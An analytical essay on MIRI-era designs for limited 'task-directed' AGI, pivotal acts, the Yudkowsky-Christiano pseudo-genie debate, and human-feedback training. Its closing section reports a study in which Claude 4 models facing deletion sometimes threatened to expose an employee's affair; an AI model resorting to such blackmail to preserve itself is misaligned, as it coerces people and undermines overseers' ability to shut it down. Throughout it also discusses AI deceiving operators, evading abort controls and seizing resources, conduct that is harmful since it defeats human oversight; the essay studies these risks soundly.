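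A task-directed AGI can stay on the lower levels if its users do more checking. Moving to a higher level saves them work but requires a more complicated goal system, which is harder to train and easier to break. It also gives the AI a model of human psychology that it could use to deceive them. Yudkowsky also worried that users may stop checking an AI that is right 99 percent of the time when they need it to be right 99.999999 percent of the time. At 99 percent, it would get about ten of every 1,000 jobs wrong.

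### What it takes to paint the cars pink

Yudkowsky used the cars to draw up a preliminary list of requirements. All of them involved problems that were open in 2016, and several of those problems are still open.

In Yudkowsky's design, the heading *Task identification problem* covers work on how to tell an AI what its next task is and which outcomes would complete it. Its purpose is to keep the AI from pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose someone holds a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and says "do this." The AI receives only an array of pixels, so it might try to get more pink into the webcam's view, or to make the programmers show it more pictures. It might paint cars white, if white paint is cheaper and looks pink under a pink light. A comment on Yudkowsky's page describes a real robot that made this kind of mistake. The commenter had heard about the experiment from the robotics researcher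 Chelsea Finn, and recalled that the task was to put a block into a slot. Finn and her colleagues demonstrated the action, trained the robot to recognize success, and then trained it to do whatever it would recognize as success. The robot put the block where it appeared on camera to be in the slot but was actually far away. The researchers apparently fixed the problem by also giving the robot the positions of its joints.

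The AI also has to limit itself to painting the cars. It might paint everything in the world pink to be sure of covering anything that might count as a car. A conservative concept of "car" should rule that out. It might paint the cars with tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the last car is done. An impact measure should discourage such a plan. Or it might fill all the space it could ever reach with tiny pink cars, or build a second AI that does so. Mild optimization should prevent this by making the AI stop when the job is done well enough.

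These parts have to work together, because an impact measure can go badly wrong on its own. An AI that tries to change as little as possible might freeze everything within reach, or alter people's brains so that nobody notices the cars are pink. Even if the measure rules out both, the AI will still push its impact as close to zero as it can, so it will search for gaps in the measure. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would get the cars painted with fairly little impact and then say it was finished.

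The AI must not hurt anyone while painting the cars. It shouldn't shoot people who stand between the painter and a car, run them over by accident, or choose a poisonous paint because it costs less. An impact measure probably can't prevent all of these harms, because repainting a billion cars is already an enormous change to the world, and a measure of total change might barely register one pedestrian's death. The AI also needs some idea of which side effects people mind. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* treats this as one large communication problem. The users have to convey what would count as success and which side effects they would accept, the AI has to find a plan that fits, and the users have to be able to confirm that it does.

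People also need an abort button that stops the work as well as the AI. If the AI has already released the tiny machines when somebody switches it off, they may carry on without it. Yudkowsky explained in *Abortable plans* that an AI with an abort button would have built the machines so that a single instruction made all of them, including copies, quietly destroy themselves. He defined a plan as abortable if, at any moment, the part already carried out and the steps needed to abort it would together change the world very little. Similarly, a fleet of driverless paint trucks should pull over and park when someone presses the button, because stopping dead in the road would cause crashes. Since this definition depends on a measure of impact, a fault in that measure would also be a fault in the abort button.

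The last item on the list is that the AI should not improve itself or take control of resources beyond what the cars require. It should ask before it develops a new technology or acquires anything it does need. Without these restrictions, the instrumental incentives that Bostrom described would give it a reason to buy up the world's paint factories, and then the power stations that supply them. Mild optimization and limits on the AI's abilities should help. So should corrigibility, since an AI that wants more resources has a reason to resist anyone who takes them away.

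### Oracles, known-algorithm AIs and behaviorist genies

Arbital distinguishes three narrower kinds of task-directed AGI, all of which give up some ability in order to be safer. Bostrom treated the oracle as a separate caste, but Arbital's *Oracle* counts it as a genie that only answers questions. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* challenges the common instinct that such a system must be far safer, using a dialogue in which Alice proposes an oracle and Bob keeps finding flaws in it.

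Alice puts the oracle in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link to Earth. Bob points out that the currents in its circuits give off radio waves too. She adds three layers of simulation between the AI and its hardware, and decides not to tell it about people. Bob thinks it could deduce a great deal from its own code. Alice then limits its answers to a few bits and asks it only which of two policies would better protect the world from AI. Bob replies that even one such choice could steer the world towards a hostile AI. In the end, Alice's oracle proves theorems that people have chosen in advance, within Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. A simple program checks each proof and reports only a 1 or a 0, and thermite destroys the checker afterwards.

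Bob agrees that this might be safe, but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, has a proof. Bob asks how that would save the world. The oracle might advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but he thinks it would advance MIRI's research by a month at most, because most of that work is thinking up theorems. Letting the oracle suggest theorems would help, but would also give it a way to influence the design of future AIs. But Bob sets a very high standard, and anyone who doesn't expect a single AI to save the world could reasonably want Alice's oracle for the mathematics alone.

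A *known-algorithm* AI runs on methods that people understand and does not extensively modify itself. According to Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, its advantage over rivals might come from sheer computing power, for example running something like deep learning on a large company's whole cluster. People would monitor its processes and the problems it was working on. Because its algorithms stay the same, its developers would find it much easier to limit dangerous abilities and to work out which parts of its internal model correspond to things in the world. But they might have less freedom in how they gave it orders. For example, they might have to show it thousands of labelled pictures instead of explaining in words which cars to paint.

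Developers who don't let the AGI improve itself give up whatever they would have gained from that, and nobody knew how much that would be. If the gain is large, a less careful project will get to a powerful AI first. Yudkowsky thought the approach made sense for an organization with plenty of resources and perhaps a modest technical lead, if it could do without self-improvement and not fall behind a smaller rival.

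Good intentions also don't keep such an AI from changing how it thinks. People can't rewrite their own brains, but they wanted to do arithmetic differently, so they built calculators. An AI that prefers to think another way might likewise build itself a tool, and its supervisors might not always notice. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the developers can also follow what the AI is representing as it works. Today's large models don't fully meet that condition, since people know the training algorithm but understand only part of what the models have learned.

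The *behaviorist genie* may understand materials and machines extremely well, but it models minds only in ways its makers have approved. It is named after behaviorism, the school of psychology associated with B. F. Skinner that avoided talk of what goes on inside the mind. Arbital lists four dangers that this restriction might avoid. The AI might simulate a person in such detail that the simulation was itself conscious and could suffer, which Yudkowsky called mindcrime. It might deceive or manipulate its programmers. If it understood its own mind, it might start to improve itself. And it might model a distant, hostile superintelligence closely enough to be swayed by the superintelligence's threats.

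In return, the AI loses several obvious ways of learning what its users want, even for a limited order. This could be awkward in the cars example, because predicting where a car will be on Tuesday morning requires predicting what its driver will do. The AI's makers would need to decide how much it may know about commuters. They could approve each new subject by hand, but if the AI came up with a new question about people every second, they would have 86,400 to check each day. Alternatively, the AI could detect for itself when a problem is turning into a problem about minds, and then restrict itself to a class of approved models. That would require things nobody has, including a reliable test for whether a computation amounts to a person.

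It would also require a way to keep an AI from learning a particular fact while it learns everything connected to it. *Epistemic exclusion* illustrates the difficulty with an AI that has to predict everything in the world except what is in your basement. The AI would gain accuracy by building something that isn't technically a model of the basement but serves the same purpose. When Yudkowsky wrote about the idea, nobody had investigated how to prevent this in a way that would last. A later essay, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues that such a restriction probably wouldn't last, because an AI that finds the restriction getting in the way of its job has a reason to remove it.

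Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* still describes the design as one of the few restricted AIs that might be both safer to build and powerful enough to matter. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that anyone would accept such a large loss of ability. The difficulty with drivers suggests another problem, which is that almost all important jobs on Earth involve people.

### Why Yudkowsky wanted people to study sovereigns first

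Yudkowsky thought a sovereign might be impossibly hard to build, but he advised people to think about sovereigns before task-directed AGI. In his view, many important problems occur to people only when they imagine an AI that nobody will correct, and someone who starts with a limited order tends to dismiss problems too early. Arbital recommends listing every problem with building a sovereign, then checking whether a particular limited design makes each one easier.

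The sovereign's list of problems includes understanding human values and preventing self-modification, which a person who starts from the order to paint the cars may assume don't apply. Understanding values does get easier, since the AI needs to know that people mind being run over but doesn't need a theory of the good life. Preventing self-modification gets easier only if the developers have removed the incentive for it, and giving the AI a small order doesn't remove that incentive. Manipulation of the users might even get worse, because a task-directed AGI talks to them more often than a sovereign would.

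Several of the hardest problems therefore remain, which helps explain why Yudkowsky estimated that building a genie instead of a sovereign only reduces the task from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The people giving a genie orders also face a continuing temptation to misuse it. In comments on Arbital at the end of 2015, he gave a probability of more than 50 percent that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than a cautious genie. But he also thought it possible that almost all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything its makers specify, in which case going from the genie to the sovereign might add only 1 percent to the work.

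In 2022, Yudkowsky still thought the remaining problem was no easier. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept a powerful AGI that completed one pivotal engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He did not think existing techniques were on course to produce even that.

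## What the single task was meant to achieve

Painting cars would not justify the risk of building an AGI. Yudkowsky had in mind an order that would protect the world from the next AGI, which somebody less careful might build. If a limited job could do that, people could put off the much harder problem of building a sovereign until they had time to solve it.

### Pivotal acts

The single task was meant to be a pivotal act, which Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Its opposite is an existential catastrophe, such as an AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips. Researchers at first used "pivotal" for both, but by late 2021 they used it only for the positive kind.

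In practice, an act counts as pivotal if it would change how the development of AI is likely to end, since nobody can check a claim about the next billion years. Arbital compares that development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces in it. The aces are superintelligences, red for a good outcome and black for a disaster, and the lower cards are all other AI systems. Dealing 1 percent more slowly makes no real difference. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but still not pivotal, while changing the aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red would be pivotal.

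Making a billion dollars on the stock market, curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis all fail this test. Money can pay for safety research, but it adds to a large pool of other money and doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous system. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai's post on the discussion forum LessWrong, former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor recalled suggesting that AI be used to make billions of dollars. Her colleagues answered that it had to be much bigger than that.

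One act that might pass starts with a behaviorist genie, an AI forbidden to model minds in detail. Its operators order a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They use it to copy fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give each copy about 190 years to think about alignment in a single week. The researchers might still fail, but they would no longer be in a hurry, and nobody else would have anything similar. Arbital's other candidates include making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive, and preventing all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a while and with acceptable damage. Taylor remembered people at MIRI talking about melting all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI.

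Arbital treats the choice of act as the central question about limited AI. A rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is safe but can't do anything pivotal. The aim is to find a pivotal act such that an AI that does little else would be much safer to build. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that no pivotal act can be done by an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason alone. Preventing every other AGI takes a lot of power, so an AI that can do it needs some other reason to be safe.

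### The chain of reasoning in 2017

MIRI (2017) explained in a December fundraising post how a single project might fit into a good future. It worked backward from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely have led there, until it reached something people could do at the time.

MIRI's ultimate goal was the best possible long-run future for all sentient beings. It thought people could say very little about what that future would look like, and that anyone who rushed to impose one version would make catastrophic mistakes. People would therefore need a stable period in which to improve their judgement and solve alignment for fully autonomous AI. This stability was impossible while any of several projects might soon destroy the world, so people would first have to end what MIRI called the acute risk period.

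That would take some new technology. MIRI saw several plausible candidates but expected AGI to arrive before any of them, so it thought the most likely way to get one in time was to have AGI help develop it. A project would use task-based systems to automate a fairly small set of concrete jobs in science and engineering, just enough to end the danger. The project would build a *minimal aligned AGI* for this, with only the abilities those jobs required.

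MIRI expected that a successful project would need a technical lead over its rivals and developers who could explain which problem each part of the system solved and why the parts were safe together. The developers would make only changes that left them able to explain this. MIRI doubted that most kinds of AGI could be made safe afterwards without a delay of several years, so leading researchers would have to choose designs that were easy to understand from the start. MIRI hoped its own research would help them do so.

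The chain is the most plausible history MIRI could think of for a world in which things had gone well. It is not a prediction that they will. MIRI also thought that other, less likely paths deserved some of the world's resources.

### What "minimal" means

Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* after some readers misunderstood the post. At least two took the chain for MIRI's own work plan. At least two others read "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI wanted developers to do as little safety work as possible and then switch the system on.

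"Minimal" refers to what the system can do. Bensinger wanted developers to make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and give it no more ability than the job needs. Each added ability also has to be aligned and creates another way for something to go wrong. For example, an AI that designs brain scanners doesn't need to be good at winning elections, and its makers would have less to worry about if it never learned how.

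Bensinger wrote that a good plan should work, or at least fail safely, even if the system turns out much smarter than its makers intended, so limited ability was not supposed to make up for poor design. One reader asked about building a system with a known flaw and keeping it too small for the flaw to matter. Another commenter replied that a team relying heavily on this for its first AGI would be in a really bad state. The commenter preferred a system that never runs the dangerous search, the approach also favored on Arbital.

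Issa Rice asked under the post whether the minimal aligned AGI was an extra stage, a machine that would go on to build the task-directed AGI. The wording of the chain suggests that they are the same machine. "Task-based" describes the orders it takes, and "minimal" describes how much it can do.

### A project with time to spare

The plan depends on a kind of organization that MIRI said did not exist in 2017. It would need strong security against spies and thieves, closed research that rivals couldn't copy, and enough money and staff. It would also have to put much of its effort into alignment and have what MIRI called *trustworthy command*. Bensinger explained that everyone in charge would have to understand how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and that managers without technical training must not be able to object if the technical leaders decided to delete the code or abandon the project.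 He added that a commitment to the common good includes enough humility not to carry out every idea that sounds good.

The lead matters because a cautious AI is likely to be slow. Suppose an unrestricted AI could design a brain scanner in one month and a limited one would need ten. A project with a two-year lead could use the limited AI and still have more than a year left for safety work. If its lead were three months, a rival could have an unrestricted AI running before the scanner was ready. Taylor recalled that people at MIRI expected the first project to be far enough ahead that its AI could be much less efficient than possible. This is the fast takeoff assumption again, and the plan is much weaker without it.

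### Moral hazard

A working task-directed AGI would give enormous power to the people issuing its orders. Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* uses "moral hazard" for the danger that these people will give in to the temptation to use that power in ways everyone else would consider bad, such as making themselves God-Emperors. According to Arbital, this danger lasts for as long as people use a task-directed AGI, whereas with a sovereign it comes mainly during development, when the makers may not yet have much more power than anyone else. This difference was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting a sovereign eventually.

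The members of a board that oversees the programmers could be tempted too, so Arbital suggests that both groups should have to agree to a task before the AI carries it out. This requirement has to hold in practice. If the overseers could redevelop the technology in a month so that it answered only to them, the programmers' veto would provide only a month of protection.

This arrangement guards against one group betraying the other. It offers less protection when both groups sincerely want something most people would reject, and many people would object to a private company melting their computers. Arbital doesn't cover how the rest of the world would have a say.

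### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that such plans do harm long before anyone has an AGI. He was concerned with pivotal acts in which the first successful project forcibly shuts down all the others. It might hack their computers and destroy their data, wreck their chips with tiny robots, or threaten them until they gave up.

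A project with this aim would have to hire people who could tolerate a hostile attitude towards the rest of the world. Critch expected them to have trouble cooperating with other institutions and to start distrusting each other as the team grew. If they had a powerful technology, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Departing staff would also tell other companies what the project intended. Those companies would fear for their property and even their physical safety, so they would race harder and take more risks.

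Critch had heard dozens of people defend the plan with the same argument. AGI could cause human extinction. If the first project to build a safe one lets the others continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one. The first project should therefore use its AGI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch largely accepted the premises but not the conclusion, because the argument assumes that the project has to do everything itself. He thought that well before it has an AGI, the project will probably have other surprising technology that it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help bring in regulation. He favoured humanity developing ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet, but he didn't want AGI companies to plan this.

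A commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts aren't making a logical mistake. In the commenter's view, they have little hope of persuading institutions such as the UN to act, and "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another commenter doubted the second premise because a safe AI with a lead might protect people without shutting anyone down, by producing vaccines or deterring attacks.

The first commenter is right that the dispute is mostly about whether governments will respond to evidence in time. But the harms Critch described begin as soon as a company adopts the plan, while the benefits depend on an aligned AGI that nobody has. His case is weaker against acts that use no force. Copying fifty researchers, for example, wouldn't damage anyone's property, although a project racing to do it in secret might still frighten its rivals.

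Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed spreading the work among many companies and states. His example was an "AI immune system", made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable hardware running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, and a pivotal process if different states and companies each built and installed parts of it. Critch considered the process safer because the change would come piece by piece.

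Yudkowsky asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had used the example of burning all GPUs to be frank about how scary such actions are, and that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. Critch had left out most of the details, and any system that could shut down computers everywhere would involve some coercion. But coercion under rules that many governments have accepted is different from sabotage by one company. MIRI later moved in this direction, and one aim in its 2024 strategy update is to make an international agreement among major governments more likely.

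### The move from sovereign to task

Rice also complained that MIRI had gone from planning to build a sovereign to planning to build a task-directed AGI first without explaining why, and credited Wei Dai with making the point earlier. The 2017 post had promised more detail on strategy, which Rice could not find. Bensinger apologized and said that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to find wording it felt comfortable publishing.

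Arbital gives several reasons why a limited job might be easier, but doesn't explain what changed Yudkowsky's mind or when. According to a later defence of the plan, once people know how to build AGI, a careful team might have only a year or two before somebody else destroys the world. In that time the team might finish a task-directed AGI, but almost certainly not one that carries out coherent extrapolated volition. A rushed attempt at extrapolated volition that was 95 percent right might also cause vast suffering, which would be less likely with an AI that had never modelled its operators.

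Critics doubted that the single task was any easier. To put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects, an AI would have to avoid whatever people consider undesirable, which covers a great deal of what they value. By contrast, the concept of an agent's utility function may have a fairly short mathematical definition. Defenders conceded that the limited task might be harder in principle and relied instead on the argument about the deadline. That argument helps only if people can solve the problem of side effects within the same year or two.

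Wei Dai's more basic objection was that the AI would have no good task to do. If it burned every GPU, people would start making new ones the next day and the race would resume. Yudkowsky had kept secret the task he really had in mind, but Dai thought it had similar problems.

The objection points to a conflict between keeping the task bounded and making its effect last. Burning GPUs is a bounded job, but it may only help for a while. Preventing dangerous AI for decades would help for longer, but an AI that had to keep watch all that time would be close to a sovereign. The fifty researchers are a better candidate, since the AI could finish its part and leave the rest to people. Someone might still have to hold off rival projects while the researchers worked, though at 10,000 times normal speed the researchers might not need long.

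Dai also doubted that a small team working quickly and in secret could check its own design well enough. Cryptographers have published proofs that a system was secure, let the whole field examine them, and discovered years later that one of the assumptions was wrong. Another commenter replied that experts can still build systems that are probably quite secure against certain kinds of attack. The commenter thought nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was going to anyway, it might be right for a team with a real solution to build it first. But Dai thought it was lucky that MIRI's ideas had fallen well short, because if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

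### Whether MIRI meant to build it

Dai's post originally described MIRI's plan of around 2013 as building a Friendly AI to take over the world and so reduce the risk of catastrophe. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected. He had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, and in his experience the plan was to make technical progress on alignment, build up a research field, and help important decision-makers think more clearly. He admitted he knew much less about the four or five years when MIRI kept its research confidential. He also saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising somebody who was going to build very powerful AI anyway on what to do with it.

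Taylor answered that MIRI had at least been advising others to think seriously about using aligned AI to take over the world. She left open how far MIRI itself had meant to do so. After the exchange, Dai changed his wording to "a world-altering Friendly AI".

The older evidence is less ambiguous. In a video posted in 2011, Yudkowsky said that his job was to work out how to build a friendly AI and then build one, because "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." He was more flexible in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), where he said the work didn't have to happen in MIRI's basement, but would have to happen in a project far more concerned about safety than any that then existed. He added that he had never had much hope of handing safety results to a random AGI project at the last moment. When Bensinger clarified the 2017 chain, he wrote that MIRI was not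 trying to develop AGI.

One commenter on Dai's post thought MIRI had deliberately switched from trying to build a sovereign to trying to build a limited AI around 2016, but wasn't confident of the date. Yudkowsky's comments on Arbital show him leaning towards a cautious genie by the end of 2015, so his view had probably changed before the year ended. Dai believed a plan to build a task-directed AI continued well after the switch. He guessed that intentions varied among people at MIRI, and that Yudkowsky was the keenest to be personally involved in building an AI that would change the world.

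## The dispute with Christiano over whether humans must give each order

A task-directed AGI waits for people to choose each job, and Yudkowsky expected much of its safety to come from that. Paul Christiano thought waiting had little benefit and major drawbacks. He wanted AIs to predict what their users would ask for and then do it. He and Yudkowsky argued about this in comments on Arbital in late 2015 and early 2016, years before anyone could test either idea on a capable system. AI companies have since trained their models in ways much closer to Christiano's proposal, so experiments now provide evidence about part of the dispute.

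### Act-based agents

Christiano's alternative was the *act-based agent*, an AI that chooses each action by predicting what its user would want it to do. He described three versions in an Arbital post. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would approve of most, an imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take, and a narrow value learner takes the action its user would prefer. All three rely on the user's short-term preferences, so none needs a theory of what is good for humanity.

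Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains approval direction with a person called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it, and then takes the action with the highest estimate:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(a)\right]$$

Here *R(a)* is Hugh's rating of the action *a*. A program that maximizes expected utility scores outcomes, so it may buy up the world's paint factories if that makes pink cars slightly more certain. Arthur scores the purchase itself, which Hugh would presumably rate badly.

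Christiano thought such agents could survive many mistakes about people. Even a very crude model of people predicts that users don't want their AI to kill them. An agent whose model is only roughly right will still ask its user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and the answers will improve the model. He compared the right behaviour to a point surrounded by a huge crater of good-enough behaviours that all eventually lead to the same place.

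The drawback is that if the user can't see that a plan will go wrong in ten years, an agent that does what the user would approve of will carry it out. Christiano therefore wanted users to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AIs. He thought this was realistic because users could get help from other AIs and from people they trust, and could take days over a decision that an AI makes in seconds. He proposed the approach as a temporary arrangement, to last at most until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

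Yudkowsky saw an important difference between an act-based agent and a genie. A genie's operators work out which short-term orders will serve their long-term aims, and the genie carries out the orders. An act-based agent has to reproduce that reasoning internally to predict what the operators would approve of.

### The pseudo-genie

In the comments on Arbital, Christiano proposed a thought experiment to find out how much safety the real orders provide. He starts with any genie that behaves safely when people supervise it, then imagines a pseudo-genie that differs only at the points where the original would consult a person or give them a chance to intervene. At most of those points, the pseudo-genie predicts what the person would say and acts on that prediction, but occasionally, at random, it asks them. For example, when the original would stop to ask whether it should paint the Ferrari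 in the museum, the pseudo-genie predicts a "no" and moves on to the next car.

Christiano's *weak claim* was that the pseudo-genie will cause a catastrophe only if the original genie would have caused one too or if the pseudo-genie makes an inaccurate prediction. This is nearly true by construction, since two machines that receive the same answers will do the same things. But no predictor is always right, so he also made a *strong claim* that, as long as the person behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will cause a catastrophe the original would not have caused only if it makes a prediction that is obviously and badly wrong.

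Christiano expected plenty of ordinary errors and thought they would do little lasting harm. The failure that worried both men was a capable AI pursuing goals foreign to people. An AI that misjudges which shade of pink its owner wants is still trying to do what its owner wants. Predicting that the owner would order something that would kill them is a much stranger mistake. Christiano also thought a classifier could learn to flag any instruction with even a 1 percent chance of drawing a vigorous objection. He believed it would catch most of them unless something was searching for plans it would miss.

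Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim but attached conditions. The person supervising the original genie remembers the last 99 questions, and someone who hasn't seen them may answer the next one differently. The conversion also mustn't give the AI new ways to influence its operators. And if the AI predicts people by simulating them in enough detail, the simulations might be conscious. His main reservation was that most genies worth building couldn't reliably predict people at the most critical moments, and he expected the conversion to fail there.

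His objection to the strong claim was about who decides that a prediction is obviously wrong. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the person says "red." The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The person would consider this a ridiculous error, but it is a reasonable conclusion from the nine earlier answers. The barrels stand for questions of value that earlier answers don't settle. Yudkowsky thought a person should stay involved precisely because such cases are possible.

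He also worried about errors that are reasonable one at a time. Suppose that in at least one round out of every hundred, a person would say something important, such as that the project has drifted off course. In any single round, the best guess is that they won't, so a pseudo-genie that always acts on the most probable answer could predict a hundred silences in a row. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that by the hundredth round a good predictor should be nearly certain the person will speak. But a predictor with gaps in its knowledge might not be, and things might get worse so gradually, over a million simulated rounds, that there is no last round for it to predict correctly.

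A pseudo-genie could instead draw its answers at random in proportion to their probability. If the person has a 1 percent chance of objecting in each round, it will then produce at least one objection in 100 rounds with a probability of

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 0.63$$

That matches the person's own behaviour, provided the 1 percent estimate is right. If the predictor instead estimates the chance of an objection at 0.01 percent per round, its forecast for any single round looks almost as good, but the probability of at least one objection in 100 rounds drops to about 1 percent.

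Yudkowsky's other objection was that a powerful search for proposals a person would approve may find an extreme one that they would approve by mistake and that would kill them. The AI would have correctly predicted their approval, so a bad prediction would not be the cause. This counts against using approval to build a safe AI in the first place, but it doesn't refute the pseudo-genie argument, because a genie whose owner would approve a fatal plan was unsafe before anyone converted it. Ryan Carey, another commenter, made a similar point about the crater. He argued that actions close to good ones may be fine if the AI picks from the sort of things people do, but an AI that searches for the highest score will find the exceptions.

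Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming anyone had solved the whole problem. He wanted to show only that, given good enough predictions, someone with an AI that worked well with human involvement could make one that worked with very little. He called this one step of about ten in his approach. Yudkowsky largely agreed, if "good enough" meant accurate and not merely reasonable given past data. He also conceded that if a genie could reliably predict every order it would receive, converting it into such an AI would probably take much less work than building the genie had.

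Christiano acknowledged that the AI might come to believe it was in a simulation where a hostile superintelligence was about to replace the person answering its questions. It would then predict absurd answers for reasons that seemed good to it. He saw this as the main new catastrophic risk and set it aside for the rest of the discussion.

They still disagreed about what people contribute. Christiano thought an early AI would need people because people are better at some things, especially understanding other people, so a strictly superhuman AI would not need them. Yudkowsky thought people also contribute settings that intelligence doesn't supply, such as a reluctance to give a blackmailer everything. An AI could be brilliant and perfectly consistent without that reluctance, and more thinking would not lead the AI to adopt it.

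### The cost of asking

A pseudo-genie that is nearly as safe as a genie would have the advantage of speed. Christiano argued that a genie needs a person to make every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. The number of decisions could also multiply, because people may need advice from AIs to make them, and those AIs may need human decisions too.

Suppose that each human decision requires advice from ten AI systems, and each system needs one human decision before it can advise. Three rounds of this add 10, then 100, then 1,000 decisions to the original one. If the systems predict the human's decision 99 times in 100 and ask only once, the expected additions are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. In general, with *b* advisers per decision and a probability *p* of asking, the expected number of human decisions in round *d* is

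$$(pb)^d$$

This shrinks from round to round as long as *pb* is below 1. The reduction depends on being able to make predictions without further advice.

Yudkowsky did not think a genie would be at a computational disadvantage compared with a sovereign. The two positions are easier to reconcile if they concern AIs with different jobs. An AI that performs one pivotal act for a project with a long lead may need only a few dozen orders, which people can give. But if an AI does a large share of the world's ordinary work, in competition with AIs that don't stop to ask, it can't wait for a person at every step. Developers of current software agents have mostly chosen speed over having a person approve each step.

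### Built-in or learned caution

The dispute over the pseudo-genie reflected a wider disagreement about where an AI's caution should come from. Yudkowsky suspected that developers could specify some kinds of caution, or at least teach them, without teaching the AI everything people value. He thought a cautious genie could make a burrito without predicting what humans would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would avoid changing things needlessly and report any large effects it expected, so its users could check them. He accepted that some of these checks would be unnecessary.

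Christiano doubted that this was easier. He thought an AI must predict its user about as well as an act-based agent does just to carry out instructions, and he saw little hope of defining harm without predicting what the user would call harmful. In another thread on Arbital, he proposed that the AI learn almost every item on Yudkowsky's list of requirements. If told to paint all the cars pink, the AI would treat the order as evidence about which steps its user would approve of. Because the user would reject plans with huge side effects, the AI would learn to avoid them.

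Christiano gave several reasons for starting this way. Turning a vague philosophical worry into a learning problem makes it precise, because the worry then corresponds to a higher or lower reward in some training environment. Later researchers will have better learning systems, so people working now should concentrate on whatever learning can't solve. Hand-written solutions also have a poor record in AI, and it now seemed to him that a system should learn even reasoning about probability for itself. He said that experiments would have to show which kinds of caution are hard to learn. He and Yudkowsky expected different results, but he hoped they could agree that the question was empirical.

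Yudkowsky worried that the answer might come too late. If simple systems misbehaved, Christiano could say that better prediction would fix them, and the world might end before anyone found out whether it did. Yudkowsky could likewise discount good behavior, because test problems just like the training problems would leave the important part of the assumption untested. He also cared more about transparency, since he thought it dangerous to rely on a system whose makers don't understand how it works. He did not object to pursuing both approaches at once.

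Christiano's plan needs somebody who can judge the AI's work. In a related exchange about having an AI make a safe burrito, Christiano (2016) hoped that a judge only modestly more powerful than the AI would be enough. He said the biggest open problem in his approach was finding a way for the judge to win.

### Training with human feedback

Companies later trained chatbots in a way that resembles approval direction. People judge a chatbot's answers, a second model, called a *preference model*, learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the chatbot to give answers that the preference model rates highly. The preference model's predictions correspond to Arthur's estimate of Hugh's ratings. But developers usually use the preference model only during training, so the finished chatbot doesn't check each action against a predicted rating before acting.

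The method worked fairly well for conversation and less well when the same models began to use tools and act on their own. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, the model learns from a company's email that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude 4 sometimes threatened to expose the affair. The researchers concluded that gaps in the safety training were largely responsible, because nearly all of that training had consisted of chats without tools.

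The models often stated in their reasoning what was wrong with the plan. In one sample, a model notes that using the affair could count as blackmail, concludes that its assigned goal matters more, and goes ahead. So Christiano was right, at least here, that predicting human disapproval is fairly easy, but the prediction didn't stop the model. A pseudo-genie would by definition act on its predictions, and training had not reliably made Claude 4 do that.

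The preference model also did badly. Choosing training examples for these situations by its scores gave Kutasov and colleagues worse results than using another language model as a judge. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated about what good behaviour looks like there. This is a small, harmless instance of Yudkowsky's prediction that a model of human approval would become unreliable in a new kind of situation.

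The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turns down a temptation very similar to those in the tests. This lowered its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of examples brought it to about 1 percent. Chats in which a human user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice worked just as well, with one twenty-eighth as much training text. They also improved the model's results on a broader audit of its behaviour, whereas training directly on the tests did not improve results on audits kept out of training.

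This is good evidence for Christiano's approach, since practice in giving advice changed how the model acted when it faced a dilemma itself. It also shows how easily developers can fool themselves, because anyone who looked only at the original tests would have thought direct training had solved the problem.

### Anthropic's constitution

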